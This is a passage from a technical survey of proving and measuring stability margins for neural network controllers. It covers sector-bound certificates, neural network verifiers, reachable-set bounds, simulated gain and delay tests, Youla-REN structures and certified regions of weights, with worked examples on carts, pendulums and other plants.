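An inequality then replaces each curve. The graph of tanh lies between the horizontal axis and the diagonal, so an input v and its output q always satisfy

q(v − q) ≥ 0.

Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers*, an earlier version of the method without the disk margin, call this a sector bound. The ReLU curve satisfies it too. The plant error gets a similar inequality. If an unknown system turns a signal v into a signal w and its gain is at most a, then

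∫(a²v² − w²)dt ≥ 0

over any period that starts at time zero. Both inequalities are quadratic constraints, meaning that they contain only squares and products of signals, so they combine easily with a quadratic Lyapunov function.

This step makes the proof manageable but pessimistic. The sector bound admits every curve between the axis and the diagonal, including one that changes over time, and the proof has to hold for all of them. The constraint on the plant error also admits nonlinear and time-varying errors, which the classical disk margin excludes. Junnarkar and colleagues note that filters in the constraint could restrict it to linear errors. Without these filters, the disk size they can certify may be smaller than the true one.

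The proof itself is a search for a matrix X. Let z list the states of the plant and the controller, and let V = zᵀXz. The search looks for a positive definite X and non-negative multipliers λ such that

dV/dt + λₚ(a²v² − w²) + 2 Σ λᵢqᵢ(vᵢ − qᵢ) ≤ 0

for all values of z, w and q, even values that the real loop never produces. In the real loop the added terms cannot be negative overall, so V can never rise above its starting value. For fixed weights and a fixed a, the unknowns enter this condition linearly. Semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation over matrices, can therefore find a solution or establish that none exists. In the rod-and-cart experiment the condition becomes one matrix with 21 rows and 27 unknowns, a small problem by the standards of the field.

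For the one-neuron controller, the whole certificate fits on a line. Write q for tanh(x) and w for the output of the plant error, whose input is v = −2x − 2q + w/2. The state then obeys dx/dt = −x − 2q + w. With a = 2/3, V = (4/3)x², λₚ = 1 and 4/3 as the neuron's multiplier, the left side of the condition equals

−(8/9)(x − w − q/2)² − (2/3)q²,

which is never positive. The controller therefore has a disk margin of at least 0.667 for motions of any size, which is the value that linear analysis gave far from zero.

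Engineers find the largest disk size they can certify by repeating the search with different values of a. For the one-neuron controller, they start with the interval from 0 to 2, and the search fails at 1, succeeds at 0.5, fails at 0.75 and succeeds at 0.625. Each attempt halves the remaining interval, so ten attempts locate the limit to within 0.002.

Some controllers have no certificate of this kind. When the neuron supplies all of the control, as in u = −4 tanh(x), the sector bound also admits q = 0, which leaves the unstable plant without any control. The search for a certificate must then fail, and this result is correct because the loop diverges from any start beyond 4.0. Smaller motions still have a provable margin. While x stays between −1 and 1, tanh(x) is at least 0.76 times as large as x, and this narrower sector supports a disk margin of about 1.0.

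### Keeping the certificate during training

A network trained only for reward may have no certificate when training ends. Junnarkar and colleagues therefore restore the certificate after every training update. Their program first searches for a certificate for the new weights and keeps them unchanged if it finds one.

If the search fails, the program has to change the weights, which is harder than checking them. The condition multiplies the weights by X and by the multipliers, so searching for all of them at once is no longer a convex problem. Junnarkar and colleagues get round this by rewriting the condition in new variables, in which everything except the multiplier for the plant error enters linearly. One semidefinite program in these variables finds a controller that satisfies the condition, together with its certificate. A second program keeps that certificate and finds the weights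 closest to those that training produced. Every round ends with a controller that has its own proof, so an engineer can stop training after any of them.

Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, extend the method to nonlinear plants by putting the plant's nonlinear terms into the uncertain block and bounding them with quadratic constraints too. They also certify limits on how strongly outside disturbances affect the plant. Unlike some controllers built on the Youla parameter, theirs do not need a stabilising controller to start from.

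### What the margin cost on the rod and cart

The experiment simulates a 1 kg cart carrying a flexible rod one metre long with a 0.1 kg object at the top. The controller measures only the position of the rod's tip. Junnarkar and colleagues trained four kinds of controller three times each, and required a disk margin of 0.353 from two of the four kinds.

| Controller | Proved disk margin | Mean reward (maximum 4,000) |
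|---|---|---|
| Layered network | none | about 3,000 |
| Network with memory | none | about 3,000 |
| Network with memory, certified | at least 0.353 | about 2,250 |
| Linear controller, certified | at least 0.353 | about 1,500 |

The certified network earned three quarters as much reward as the unconstrained networks, and one and a half times as much as the linear controller with the same guarantee. This is a good argument for using a network when a stability margin is required. However, there were only three runs, and the size of the gap may not carry over to other plants or rewards.

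The paper reports how the reward varied between runs but not how the margins varied. Each certified controller has a disk margin of at least 0.353 on the design model, whatever its seed, and may have much more. The unconstrained networks may have had poor margins or good ones. The bisection would have shown how much margin could be certified for each of the twelve trained controllers, and whether ordinary training tends to produce small margins or leaves good ones unproved.

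Junnarkar and colleagues also certified the margin on a simpler plant than the one they simulated. They used a rigid model with two states for the proof and a flexible one with four for training, to show that a simple model can serve for design. The difference between the models can be calculated from their equations, using the usual stiffness of steel. Up to about 130 radians per second, the flexible rod's response stays within the gain range that the certificate allows. Near 240 radians per second the rod resonates, and its tip moves about 30 times as much as the rigid model predicts, while the certificate allows a factor of at most 1.43. The real loop may still be stable, because it may amplify such fast signals very little, but the only evidence for the flexible cart is that the simulated runs went well.

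The simulation also limits the force to 20 N, but the certified model has no such limit. The limit reduces a commanded force of 28.6 N to 0.70 of its value, which is the lowest gain the proof permits, so the proof does not cover larger commands.

### Verifiers that use the actual curves

A sector bound discards the shape of a curve, so a proof that keeps the shape should cover more cases. Neural network verifiers produce such proofs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, proves that a function F is positive for every input in a box. In a Lyapunov proof, F can be the drop in the Lyapunov function V over one time step, computed from V, the controller and the plant model.

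The program encloses each nonlinear operation between two straight lines and combines the lines, working backwards from the output to the input. The result is a linear function that never exceeds F, and its smallest value lies at a corner of the box. Keeping the bounds as functions of the input makes them much tighter. For example, if x is between −1 and 1, bounding the two terms of x − ReLU(x) separately, by −1 to 1 and 0 to 1, gives a lower bound of −2. The line (x + 1)/2 is never below ReLU(x) on this range, so the difference is at least (x − 1)/2, which gives a lower bound of −1, the exact minimum.

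When the bound is too loose to be conclusive, the program splits the box in two and tries again on each half, because straight lines fit a curve better over a shorter range. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. It also searches for counterexamples by following the slope of F downhill from many starting points. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown". In Li and colleagues' comparison with older tools, general-purpose logic solvers and mixed-integer programs tend to scale poorly, and mixed-integer and sum-of-squares methods need networks or plants of a special form, such as piecewise-linear curves or polynomials.

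A stability proof also needs a region that the plant cannot leave, and such regions are rarely boxes. Engineers use a level set, all states with V(x) ≤ ρ, and enclose it in a box. They then use the verifier to prove that V decreases at every state in the box where V(x) ≤ ρ. If V decreases throughout the level set, no trajectory can leave it.

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) compared the two kinds of proof on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. The plant and controller each have two states, and the controller has eight neurons. In one experiment, the loop had to stay stable even if the motor's torque was up to 25% stronger or weaker than commanded. In the other, it had to limit the effect of a disturbance of up to a tenth of the motor's maximum torque. The table gives the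 area of certified starting angles and speeds, in rad·rad/s.

| Method | Uncertain torque | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic constraints | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Verifier, same controller and same V | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| Verifier, V retrained | 7.1 | 10.8 |
| Verifier, V and controller retrained | 8.1 | 12.5 |

Most of the improvement came from the verifier. With the controller and V unchanged, it certified an area 7.6 times as large in the first experiment and 51 times as large in the second. An engineer who knew only the first row might have rejected a controller that was safe over a much wider range. But the quadratic constraints took about two seconds, while training and verifying the last controller in the torque experiment took 115 minutes on a powerful desktop computer.

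The torque result is narrower than a disk margin. The constraint limits the error to 25% of the command at every instant. This allows for a motor that is too strong or too weak, even if its strength varies. A lagging motor violates the constraint because its error can be large when the command passes through zero. The certificate therefore covers changes in gain but not in phase. The earlier disk-margin method used constraints over time, which Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak leave to future work.

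The areas include every angle and speed for which some setting of the controller's two memory states lies in the certified region, so the guaranteed area may be smaller if the controller always starts with its memory at zero. The proof applies to equations that advance in steps of 0.01 seconds. It excludes a small neighbourhood of the upright position, where the strict inequality cannot hold, but an engineer could cover that neighbourhood with a matrix certificate.

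Part of the remaining looseness comes from the verifier. For the last controller in the disturbance experiment, the search found no counterexamples within an area of 13.1, but the verifier could prove only an area of 12.5. The larger area is an estimate of the most that this particular V can certify, and the pendulum may well recover from states outside it. *Robustness of Neural Network Controllers*, a Berkeley thesis, proposes bounding known curves with higher-degree polynomials as another remedy for loose constraints.

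### Following the reachable states

Engineers can also use the same bounds without a Lyapunov function. They start with a box of initial states, compute a box that contains every possible next state, and repeat. If none of the boxes touches an obstacle, the controller avoids the obstacles from every state in the first box for as many steps as they computed. The boxes are usually larger than the true sets of states, and the excess can grow with each step.

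Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, reduced this excess by penalising large boxes during training. They trained two controllers for a simulated unicycle, one with a heavy penalty and one with a light one. The controllers' sampled trajectories were almost identical, but the computed boxes were far tighter for the heavily penalised controller. Two acceptable controllers can therefore move a plant in almost the same way but differ in how easily they can be proved safe, which gives an engineer a reason to prefer the one that is easier to verify.

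Using another penalty, Chaudhury and colleagues obtained a result that holds without a time limit. The box computed for step 23 lay inside the box for step 22, so a unicycle that enters the earlier box can never leave it. The unicycle therefore stays near the goal, but the result does not prove that it settles there. None of these experiments included an error in the plant model.

The plants in all of this work are small:

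| Plant | States in the proof | Neurons in the controller | Proved property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rod on a cart, rigid model | 2, plus 2 in the controller | 16 | disk margin of 0.353 |
| Pendulum | 2, plus 2 in the controller | 8 | stability with ±25% torque, within a region |
| Unicycle | 3 | 64 | no collision in 24 steps |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 96 | no collision in 20 steps |

The quadrotor model is simpler than its six states suggest, because it describes only position and velocity and leaves out the aircraft's tilting. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a harder case, a benchmark on the Lyapunov stability of a neural controller for a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed the benchmark and replaced the aircraft's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so that entrants would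 not have to handle trigonometric functions. A proof for that benchmark applies to the ReLU network, and extending it to the aircraft's equations would require a bound on the difference between the two.

### Raising the gain or the delay until the loop fails

Engineers can measure a stability margin when they cannot prove one. Shin, He and Tsourdos (2019) did this for a simulated missile in *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design*. Their network sets the gains of a conventional three-loop autopilot according to the flight condition, rather than moving the fins directly. Because the resulting controller is nonlinear, they based their measurements on the physical meaning of the margins.

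To find the gain margin, Shin and colleagues multiplied the actuator command by a growing factor until the loop became unstable. To find the phase margin, they delayed the command by a growing time Δt until the loop became unstable, and read the oscillation frequency f in hertz from the simulation. The phase margin in degrees is then 360 f Δt. For example, a loop that started to oscillate twice a second at a delay of 70 milliseconds would have a phase margin of about 50°. They report that at heights of 6, 8 and 10 km, the gain margins were above 6 dB and the phase margins above 45°, which meet typical design criteria.

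Shin and colleagues report margins only for the network with the highest reward in any training episode, not for other networks from the same training or for other seeds. Their gain test only raises the gain, but for an unstable plant the dangerous change can be a loss of gain. The one-neuron controller, for example, tolerates any increase but not every decrease. In separate simulations, they changed the missile's aerodynamic coefficients by up to 40% in either direction and found that only the transient response suffered. This result supports the margins but does not replace a test with a weak actuator.

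The one-neuron controller also shows how much a measured margin depends on the starting states. When every run starts within a distance of 1 from the target, the loop appears stable until the actuator strength falls to 0.28. Starts within a distance of 5 raise that limit to 0.42, and only very distant starts bring it close to the true value of 0.5.

As delay increases, small motions become unstable before large ones. The one-neuron loop tolerates a delay of 0.34 seconds near zero and 0.60 seconds far from zero, where the controller reacts less strongly. At a delay of 0.4 seconds, tiny deviations therefore grow into a sustained but bounded oscillation. The loop would pass a test that checks only for divergence but fail one that requires the plant to settle. Margin tests for a neural controller therefore need both small and large initial deviations, and a definition of failure that the engineer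 fixes in advance.

Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, give such a definition for a pendulum on a rotating arm. Their controllers are linear, with four gains, but the test needs no model and would work equally well with a network. They start the pendulum near its upright position and run the control loop for five seconds. A run counts as stable if, during the last second, the arm stays within 8° of its target and the pendulum within 4° of its own. A delay or gain passes if five runs in a row are stable. A binary search then finds the largest passing delay in a list, which takes about four rounds for a list of 16.

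The binary search assumes that a loop that fails at one delay also fails at every longer delay. Some loops become stable again at a longer delay, so the search could report too large a margin for them. Five-second simulations can also miss failures. Turchetta and colleagues found several controllers that passed these simulations but failed longer ones, and they acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee on the estimation error.

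The measured margins were still useful in practice. Turchetta and colleagues tuned five controllers in simulation for performance alone, five for performance and delay margin, and five for performance and gain margin (tolerance of reduced gain). They ran each controller five times on the real pendulum. The controllers tuned for performance alone failed in 80% of the runs, those tuned with the delay margin in 32%, and those tuned with the gain margin in none. When the researchers added 2 g to the pendulum, the failure rates were 100%, 84% and 0%. They suspect that the gain margin did better because its estimates are less noisy. With only five controllers of each kind tested on one machine, the evidence that the gain margin is better than the delay margin is weak, but the evidence that using either margin helps is stronger.

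### Bounds from proofs and bounds from failures

A sound proof gives a lower bound on the margin, because the loop tolerates at least the changes that the proof covers. A change that destabilises the loop gives an upper bound. For the one-neuron controller, the certificate gives a disk margin of at least 0.667. With the actuator strength reduced to 0.45, a run that starts at x = 10 diverges. A gain factor f corresponds to a disk size of 2|f − 1|/(f + 1), so the disk margin is at most 0.759. A run at a strength of 0.49 from x = 50 also diverges, which lowers the upper bound to 0.685.

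A run in which the loop stays stable gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the margin. The missile's gain margin of more than 6 dB means that the loop stayed stable at doubled gain in the simulated flights, but another flight might have failed at a lower gain. Confidence in such a margin depends on how thoroughly the engineer searched for failures. The counterexample search in α,β-CROWN is a more systematic version of the same test because it moves the starting state towards the worst case.

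The two bounds bracket the true margin only if they apply to the same plant. For the rod and cart, a test with the flexible model could find a failure inside the certified disk without contradicting the proof, because the proof covers only the rigid model. Such a failure would mean that the rigid model is too simple.

Delays need a separate proof because, at high enough frequencies, even the shortest delay lies outside any disk. A pure delay of τ seconds corresponds to a disk size of 2 tan(ωτ/2) at frequency ω, which grows without limit as the lag approaches 180°. For a linear loop, engineers can ignore those high frequencies if the loop hardly amplifies them, and convert the phase margin into a delay margin at the frequency where L has magnitude one. A nonlinear loop has no single such frequency for every size of motion, so the certified 20° for the rod and cart cannot be converted into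 milliseconds. A simulated delay test therefore gives information that the certificate lacks.

### What a new parameter set invalidates

Unless a certificate covers a range of weights, engineers can reuse only the parts of the evidence that do not depend on the weights.

| Evidence | Still usable | To be repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix certificate | plant model, limits on the plant error, sector bounds | check of the old certificate; if it fails, the search for X and the multipliers, and the bisection |
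| Certificate from a verifier | plant model, required property | counterexample search and splitting of boxes; if they fail, training of a new V |
| Reachable boxes | plant model, starting box, obstacles | every box from the first step on |
| Simulated margins | simulation, starting states, definition of failure | every run at every operating point |

Checking an old matrix certificate takes little computation, because it only requires the eigenvalues of one matrix. The check is likely to succeed after a small adjustment of the weights, but much less likely to after training from a new seed. Even if the new network differs from the old one only in the order of its neurons, the engineer has to reorder the multipliers to match. Searching for a new certificate took seconds on the pendulum, so an engineer could repeat the search for hundreds of retrained controllers of that size.

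The verifier took 96 minutes to check the final controller in the torque experiment, so verifying 100 such controllers one after another would take almost a week on the same computer. For larger plants, engineers may have to screen retrained controllers with simulated margin tests and counterexample searches, and run the full proof only on the one they intend to use.

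## Proofs that cover many parameter sets at once

A verifier that takes an hour and a half to check one small controller is too slow for an engineer who retrains often. A single proof can cover many networks in three ways. The engineer can build the controller so that the loop is stable with any weights, keep the network's output close to that of a certified controller, or prove stability for every set of weights in a region.

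### Stability built into the structure

Barbara and colleagues call their controller the Youla-REN. It starts from the linear Youla–Kučera result, in which a free stable system Q generates every stabilising controller, and puts a neural network in the place of Q. At each time step, the controller does the following:

1. A base controller, which the engineer designed beforehand, computes a command that would stabilise the plant by itself.
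2. An observer, which runs a model of the plant, predicts the measurement.
3. The controller subtracts the prediction from the real measurement to get the prediction error.
4. The network computes a correction from the present and past prediction errors, and the controller adds it to the base command. The network can also receive known inputs, such as a planned path.

The network itself must be stable in two senses. It must be contracting, meaning that two copies with different memories converge exponentially when given the same input. It must also have a finite Lipschitz constant, which limits how much its output can change for a given change in its input.

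Ordinary training could destroy both properties. The network in the Youla-REN, a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), keeps them because a formula computes its working weights from a list of unrestricted numbers θ. A one-number version shows the principle. If the memory q follows

qₜ₊₁ = tanh(θ) qₜ + input,

the factor tanh(θ) lies between −1 and 1 for every real θ, so old inputs always fade. The REN's formula does the same for whole matrices of weights. Training can therefore change θ freely, whereas the disk-margin method in the previous section has to restore a certificate after each update.

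The guarantee holds for every seed and every stage of training, including the random starting weights. It applies to θ, not to the working weights, so rounding or editing the working weights afterwards may move them out of the stable set.

It also depends on the other two parts. The base controller must already make the plant's motions converge. The observer must be contracting too, and its predictions must be exact when its estimate starts at the true state and nothing disturbs the plant.

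A structure this safe could exclude many good controllers, so Barbara and colleagues also prove converse results that give the conditions under which the structure covers every controller with the desired kind of stability.

| Plant | Kind of stability | Does a stable network guarantee it? | Does the structure cover every such controller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | motions converge | yes | yes |
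| Nonlinear, all states measured | motions converge | yes | yes |
| Nonlinear, incomplete measurements | bounded disturbances have bounded effects | yes | yes, if the base controller has a finite gain |
| Nonlinear, incomplete measurements, unknown disturbances | motions converge | no | yes, for a common type of base controller and observer |

The converse proof starts with any stabilising controller K and has the network compute K's command minus the base command. The Youla-REN adds the base command back, so the plant receives the command K would have sent. The proof requires this network to be stable, which it is if K also stabilises the observer.

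A small counterexample explains the "no" in the table. The plant is

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5|xₜ| + uₜ + wₜ,

where w is an unknown disturbance. The plant is stable, so the base controller does nothing. The observer runs the same equation without w, and the correction is u = min(2.5 − 5e, 0), where e is the prediction error. Without a disturbance, all motions converge. With a constant disturbance of 2, a run that starts at x = 0 with an estimate of −1 settles at −1.44. A run that starts at x = −1 with an estimate of 0 keeps cycling through about 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3.

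In a linear plant, the command affects the plant and the observer equally, so it cancels out of the prediction error. The absolute value prevents this cancellation, so the correction influences its own input. Barbara and colleagues prove that the motion still stays in a tube around the undisturbed motion, with a radius proportional to the size of the disturbance. But a tester can no longer use a good run from one start to predict the behaviour from another start in the same steady wind.

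A better observer can remove the problem in this example. If it starts each prediction from the latest measurement of x, the prediction error equals the disturbance regardless of the command, and every run settles at −3.67.

### Simulations with the Youla-REN

Barbara and colleagues tested the structure in three simulations. In one of them, the reward worked directly against stability. It penalized control effort, and penalized effort above a soft limit 500 times as heavily, so the policy with the smallest penalty was to do nothing and let the plant diverge. In training runs from ten seeds, the Youla-REN reduced the penalty well below the base controller's and kept the loop stable.

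Another simulation used Doyle's 1978 plant, on which the optimal controller has almost no margin. The researchers compared the Youla-REN with a network of the same type that received the raw measurements instead of the prediction errors. Each training run covered 100 simulated seconds. The Youla-RENs converged smoothly to nearly the optimal cost. The comparison networks never came close to it, and some became unstable during training. Two of them, saved after 1,500 and 4,000 rounds of training, seemed to stabilise the plant for 100 seconds but diverged in longer runs.

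The last plant was a linearised cart with a 10-metre pole whose mass could range from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. The observer used one nominal mass, so its model was slightly wrong and the prediction errors again depended on the commands. The researchers therefore limited the network's gain according to the small-gain theorem, and used a filter to allow more gain at frequencies where the loop responds weakly. Prediction errors respond much less to the commands than raw measurements do, so with the researchers' settings the theorem allowed the Youla-REN more than 200 times the gain of a network that received raw measurements.

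The Youla-REN was stable and close to optimal across the range of masses. A network without a gain limit, added to the same base controller, performed well with most masses but became unstable with light poles, which was hardly visible within the training period. Networks without a base controller or observer did not reliably find a stabilising controller, although Barbara and colleagues accept that longer training or more tuning might help.

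The structure requires an observer, and therefore a good model. For a complex robot, building that observer may be harder than training the network. The REN also has to solve an equation at every time step, which can be slow for a large network.

Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses*, give a related structure for nonlinear plants that are already stable or that a simple controller has stabilised. It covers exactly the controllers that keep such a plant stable. They point out that an engineer can stop training early and still have a stable controller. They also give conditions under which the loop stays stable when the model inside the controller differs from the plant.

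### Networks close to a certified controller

Sometimes the engineer already has a controller with a proof and wants a network that imitates it. Take the unstable plant

dx/dt = x + u

with the reference controller u = −2x. If the network's output is −2x + e(x), where e is its imitation error, the closed loop obeys

dx/dt = −x + e(x).

If the error never exceeds 0.1, x moves back towards zero whenever it is more than 0.1 away, and its distance beyond 0.1 shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t). Any network within 0.1 of the reference therefore brings the state to within 0.1 of zero, whatever its weights, size or activation functions. From x = 5, the state comes within 0.15 of zero in at most 4.6 seconds. The network has to meet the bound only between −5 and 5, because the state never leaves that range.

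The bound does not prove that the state reaches zero. With a constant error of 0.1, the plant settles at x = 0.1. With an error of 0.1 tanh(100x), the state moves away from zero and settles near 0.1 or −0.1. Proving convergence requires a limit on how quickly the error can change. If e(0) = 0 and the error's Lipschitz constant ℓ is below 1, then |e(x)| ≤ ℓ|x|, and the state shrinks to zero at least as fast as e^(−(1−ℓ)t).

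In *Neural network controllers for uncertain linear systems*, Fabiani and Goulart (2022) study ReLU networks that approximate traditional controllers for linear plants whose model is uncertain within a known set. Their stability conditions use the same two numbers, the largest approximation error and the error's Lipschitz constant. Mixed-integer optimisation computes both exactly instead of estimating them from samples.

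The reference determines how much error the loop can absorb:

| Reference | Final distance from zero, for errors up to 0.1 | Limit on the error's Lipschitz constant | Delay margin of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1x | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.94 s |
| −2x | 0.1 | 1 | 0.60 s |
| −6x | 0.02 | 5 | 0.24 s |

A stronger reference allows a larger family of networks but, as with the cart, tolerates less delay.

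In *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, Talukder and Kumar (2021) use a controller that adds a neural network's output to that of a linear gain. Their algorithm searches jointly for the gain, the largest allowed Lipschitz constant for the network, and a set of starting states. With any network under that limit, a plant that starts in the set stays within a given safe range of states and converges to the target. A tunable weight controls whether the search favours a larger starting set or a larger family of allowed networks. Training then maximises reward within that family.

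The method works for nonlinear plants whose parameters vary within known bounds, and for any activation function. It assumes that the controller measures every state, that the network's output is zero at the target, and that the target stays an equilibrium for all parameter values. A drone with an unknown payload would violate the last condition unless another part of the controller supplied the extra lift. The search may stop at a local optimum, which would make the certified family smaller than necessary but still valid.

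Engineers can also compare the motions of the two loops instead of the outputs of the two controllers. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (2022) derives worst-case limits on the squared difference between the outputs of the neural loop and an ideal reference loop, allowing for uncertainties such as unmodelled dynamics and time delays. The loops' motions are closer to what a pilot or customer would notice, but the proof again involves the plant.

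These families include only controllers close to one reference, so they leave out many good ones. For example, the controller u = −6x stabilises the plant, but it differs from the reference, −2x, by 4x, which is four times the allowed amount. Distance conditions therefore suit controllers trained by imitation better than those trained by reward, which can learn a quite different strategy.

### Equal controllers with different tolerance for errors

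On the same plant, consider a network with two weights in a row and no activation function:

u = w₁w₂x.

The loop is stable when w₁w₂ is below −1. The weights (1, −2) and (100, −0.02) both give u = −2x, so no test of the plant's motion can distinguish them. An error of +0.01 in w₂ changes the first pair to (1, −1.99), which is still stable, and the second to (100, −0.01), which gives dx/dt = 0. The state then stays constant, and any larger error in the same direction makes it diverge.

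The danger depends on the kind of error. A processor that rounds all weights to the same step size makes errors of similar absolute size in each, so (100, −0.02) is risky. Floating-point storage makes errors proportional to each weight. Both pairs can tolerate losing almost half of w₂, so ordinary floating-point rounding endangers neither.

In *Robust, Fragile, or Optimal?*, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997) warned, with examples, that optimal and robust design methods can produce fragile controllers. They found that the fragility usually came with very poor gain and phase margins. In the two-weight network, by contrast, the two versions have identical margins and differ only in how the controller is stored.

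Doyle's plant shows both effects. With q = σ = 60, the optimal regulator gain f is 10. If the controller is stored as a single transfer function, the loop becomes unstable when all the numerator coefficients are 2% too large. If the regulator and filter are stored separately, and the filter receives the command the regulator actually sends, the loop is stable for every f above 2. The second version tolerates much larger errors in the stored gain, but a plant that responds 2% too strongly destabilises both. Barbara and colleagues add that optimal and unstable controllers for this plant can lie very close together in parameter space, which makes training difficult.

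A bound on weight errors can draw on the distance condition for networks near −2x. If both weights have errors of at most δ, the output changes by at most

(|w₁|δ + |w₂|δ + δ²)|x|.

The loop stays stable while the factor in front of |x| is below 1. This allows errors up to 0.30 for (1, −2) and up to 0.01 for (100, −0.02). The true limit for (1, −2) is 0.38. The bound is lower because it also counts errors that make the control stronger, which are harmless here.

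### Certified regions of weights

The exact limit of 0.38 certifies a square of half-width 0.38 around (1, −2), in which every pair of weights gives a stable loop. The corresponding square around (100, −0.02) has a half-width of only 0.01. If each weight has its own limit, the largest certified rectangle allows changes of just under 0.29 and 0.59 around (1, −2), and 29 and 0.0059 around (100, −0.02). These two rectangles have the same area and contain the same controllers, so the result no longer depends on how the weights are scaled.

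Real networks have too many weights for this algebra, so programs work with intervals. Suppose a neuron has inputs 3 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of zero, so its sum is 0.5. If each weight and the bias can move by up to 0.1 in either direction, the sum can move by up to 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.5, so it lies between 0 and 1. The program passes such intervals from layer to layer, so it never has to check individual combinations of weights.

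Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to a closed loop in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, and the controller draws its weights from these distributions. Because the usual bell-shaped distributions are unbounded, a few draws will almost always be dangerous. They prove safety for all weights within a certain distance of their means, and the controller discards any draw outside that range.

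The proof uses an invariant, a set of states that the plant cannot leave. The set must contain every starting state and no unsafe state. Every choice of weights in the box must lead from each state in the set to a state in the set. A second network marks which states belong to the set, and a solver searches for a violation of these conditions. If the solver finds one, the researchers add it to the training data and retrain the second network.

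The proof holds even if the controller draws new weights at every step. Separate stability proofs for each controller in a family would not cover this case, because switching between controllers that are each stable on their own can make the loop unstable.

The table gives the largest boxes that Lechner and colleagues proved safe, in standard deviations (σ) of the weights.

| Plant | Random weights from the second layer on | Random weights in all layers |
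|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear plant | 2σ | 0.5σ |
| Pendulum | 2σ | 1.5σ |
| Collision avoidance | 2σ | 1.5σ |

These proofs took between 40 seconds and 15 minutes. Without retraining on the solver's counterexamples, only the linear plant with random weights in all layers had a certified box (0.2σ).

A 2σ box contains only a small share of the networks that the distributions describe. Each weight has about a 95% probability of falling inside its interval, so 100 independent weights all do so less than 1% of the time. The proof therefore covers a controller that discards draws outside the box, but provides little assurance about a typical draw.

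Certified regions can also protect a network during later training. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin, 2025) searches for the largest connected region of weights in which a network meets a specification. If an update takes the weights outside this region, the method moves them back into it. The guarantee then holds whatever data or training algorithm produced the update.

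*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applied this to controllers that must learn a new task without becoming unsafe on an old one. The paper calls the certified region a Rashomon set, although its members have safety in common and may perform very differently. The engineer marks an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state in the next step. A program then finds a large box of weights in which the network prefers a safe action in every state where an unsafe one exists.

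The program proves this preference using a sufficient condition. If a state has M safe actions and the network gives them a total probability above M/(M + 1), at least one safe action is more probable than any unsafe action. For example, if three actions are safe and one is unsafe, a total above 75% means that at least one safe action has a probability above 25% and the unsafe action has less than 25%.

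The researchers tested the method on a 4-by-4 grid in which the controller has to reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. The new task had holes in different places. The averages cover ten seeds.

| Training on the new task | Critical states with a safe choice, old task | Safe runs, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
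| Penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Weights kept in the certified box | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

In a second grid world, all the runs were safe even without a constraint. But a check of every critical state showed that the unconstrained networks would have chosen an unsafe action in 7% of these states.

The method needs a finite list of states and at least one safe action in each critical state. Plants with momentum often violate the second condition. A car that is too close to a wall may be unable to avoid it, even though the collision is still several steps away. An engineer would have to mark such states as unsafe, which requires a model of the car's motion. Anisimov and colleagues also note that their interval bounds become looser in deeper networks, so the certified box may become very small.

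### Reusing a proof after retraining

An old Lyapunov function can show in advance how much a retrained network may differ from the old one. The first section proved that controller A, which applies the force −x − 2v to the cart, is stable with V = 1.5x² + xv + 0.5v². If a new controller applies the force −x − 2v + e, the derivative of V becomes

−(x² + v²) + (x + v)e.

This stays negative if |e| is less than 0.7 times √(x² + v²). Every network that meets this limit is stable, and the engineer does not have to search for a new V.

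The limit has to hold in all states, including untested ones. The unstable controller B from the first section matches controller A on the tested motions, but elsewhere their difference reaches 2.1 times √(x² + v²), three times the limit.

Differential verification provides the kind of bound this check needs. *Reference-Tail Trust* (2026) describes it as an offline method that bounds the difference between two fixed networks. The allowed difference shrinks to zero near the target, so the engineer must also bound the Lipschitz constant of the difference or accept that the plant may settle slightly off target.

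An invariant from an old proof can also speed up the search for a new one. Lechner and colleagues enlarge their box of weights in steps and begin each search with the invariant from the last successful one. They report that this is much faster than starting from scratch each time. After retraining, an engineer could likewise check the old invariant first and, only if it fails, use it to start the search for a new one.

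| Proof | What to check for a network from a new seed | What to repeat if the plant changes |
|---|---|---|
| Youla-REN | nothing about the weights | the proofs for the base controller and the observer |
| Distance from a reference | the largest error and its Lipschitz constant | the reference's proof and the error limits |
| Region of weights | whether every weight lies in its interval | the proof for the whole region |

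Checking whether a network's weights lie in a certified region is the easiest check, but a network trained from a new seed will usually fail it. Certified regions are therefore useful for rounding and small updates. For networks trained from new seeds, engineers need a proof that depends on the network's structure or output.

### Margins, performance and collisions

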